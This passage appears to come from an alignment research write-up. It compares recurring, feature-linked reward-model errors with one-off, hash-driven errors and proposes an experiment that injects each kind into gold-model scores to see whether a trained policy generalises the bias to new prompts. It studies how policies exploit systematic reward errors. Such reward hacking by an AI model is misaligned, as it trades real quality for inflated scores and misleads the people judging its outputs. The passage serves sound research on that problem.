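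The evidence favours the view that one-off and recurring errors differ in degree. One-off errors mostly slow learning and make its result less predictable, while recurring errors push the policy in the same direction on every prompt and can change its behaviour on prompts it has never seen. But the reward models used by Wang and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues make both kinds of error, so we can't tell from their results how much each kind contributes.

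An experiment could separate the effects of recurring and one-off errors by treating a gold reward model as the truth and adding errors to its scores. In the recurring version, answers with a chosen feature, such as a list, would score 0.5 too high and all others 0.5 too low. In the one-off version, a hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number, would choose between the same two errors for each exact answer. The same text would always get the same error, but changing one word could reverse it. The hash would have to raise scores as often as the feature does at each level of quality, so that best-of-n from the starting policy would lose the same amount of quality on average in both versions. A third version would choose the error from the prompt alone, so all answers to a prompt would share it.

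The researchers would train the same policy on each version with several seeds and test it on new prompts. If the feature model is right, the average error on those prompts should climb towards 0.5 in the recurring version and stay near its starting value in the other two, and the policy should learn more slowly in the one-off version. If the error climbs just as far in the one-off version, the distinction between recurring and one-off errors is wrong. The researchers could also switch to the gold scores once nearly every answer has the feature, to test whether the damage lasts after the error stops driving updates.
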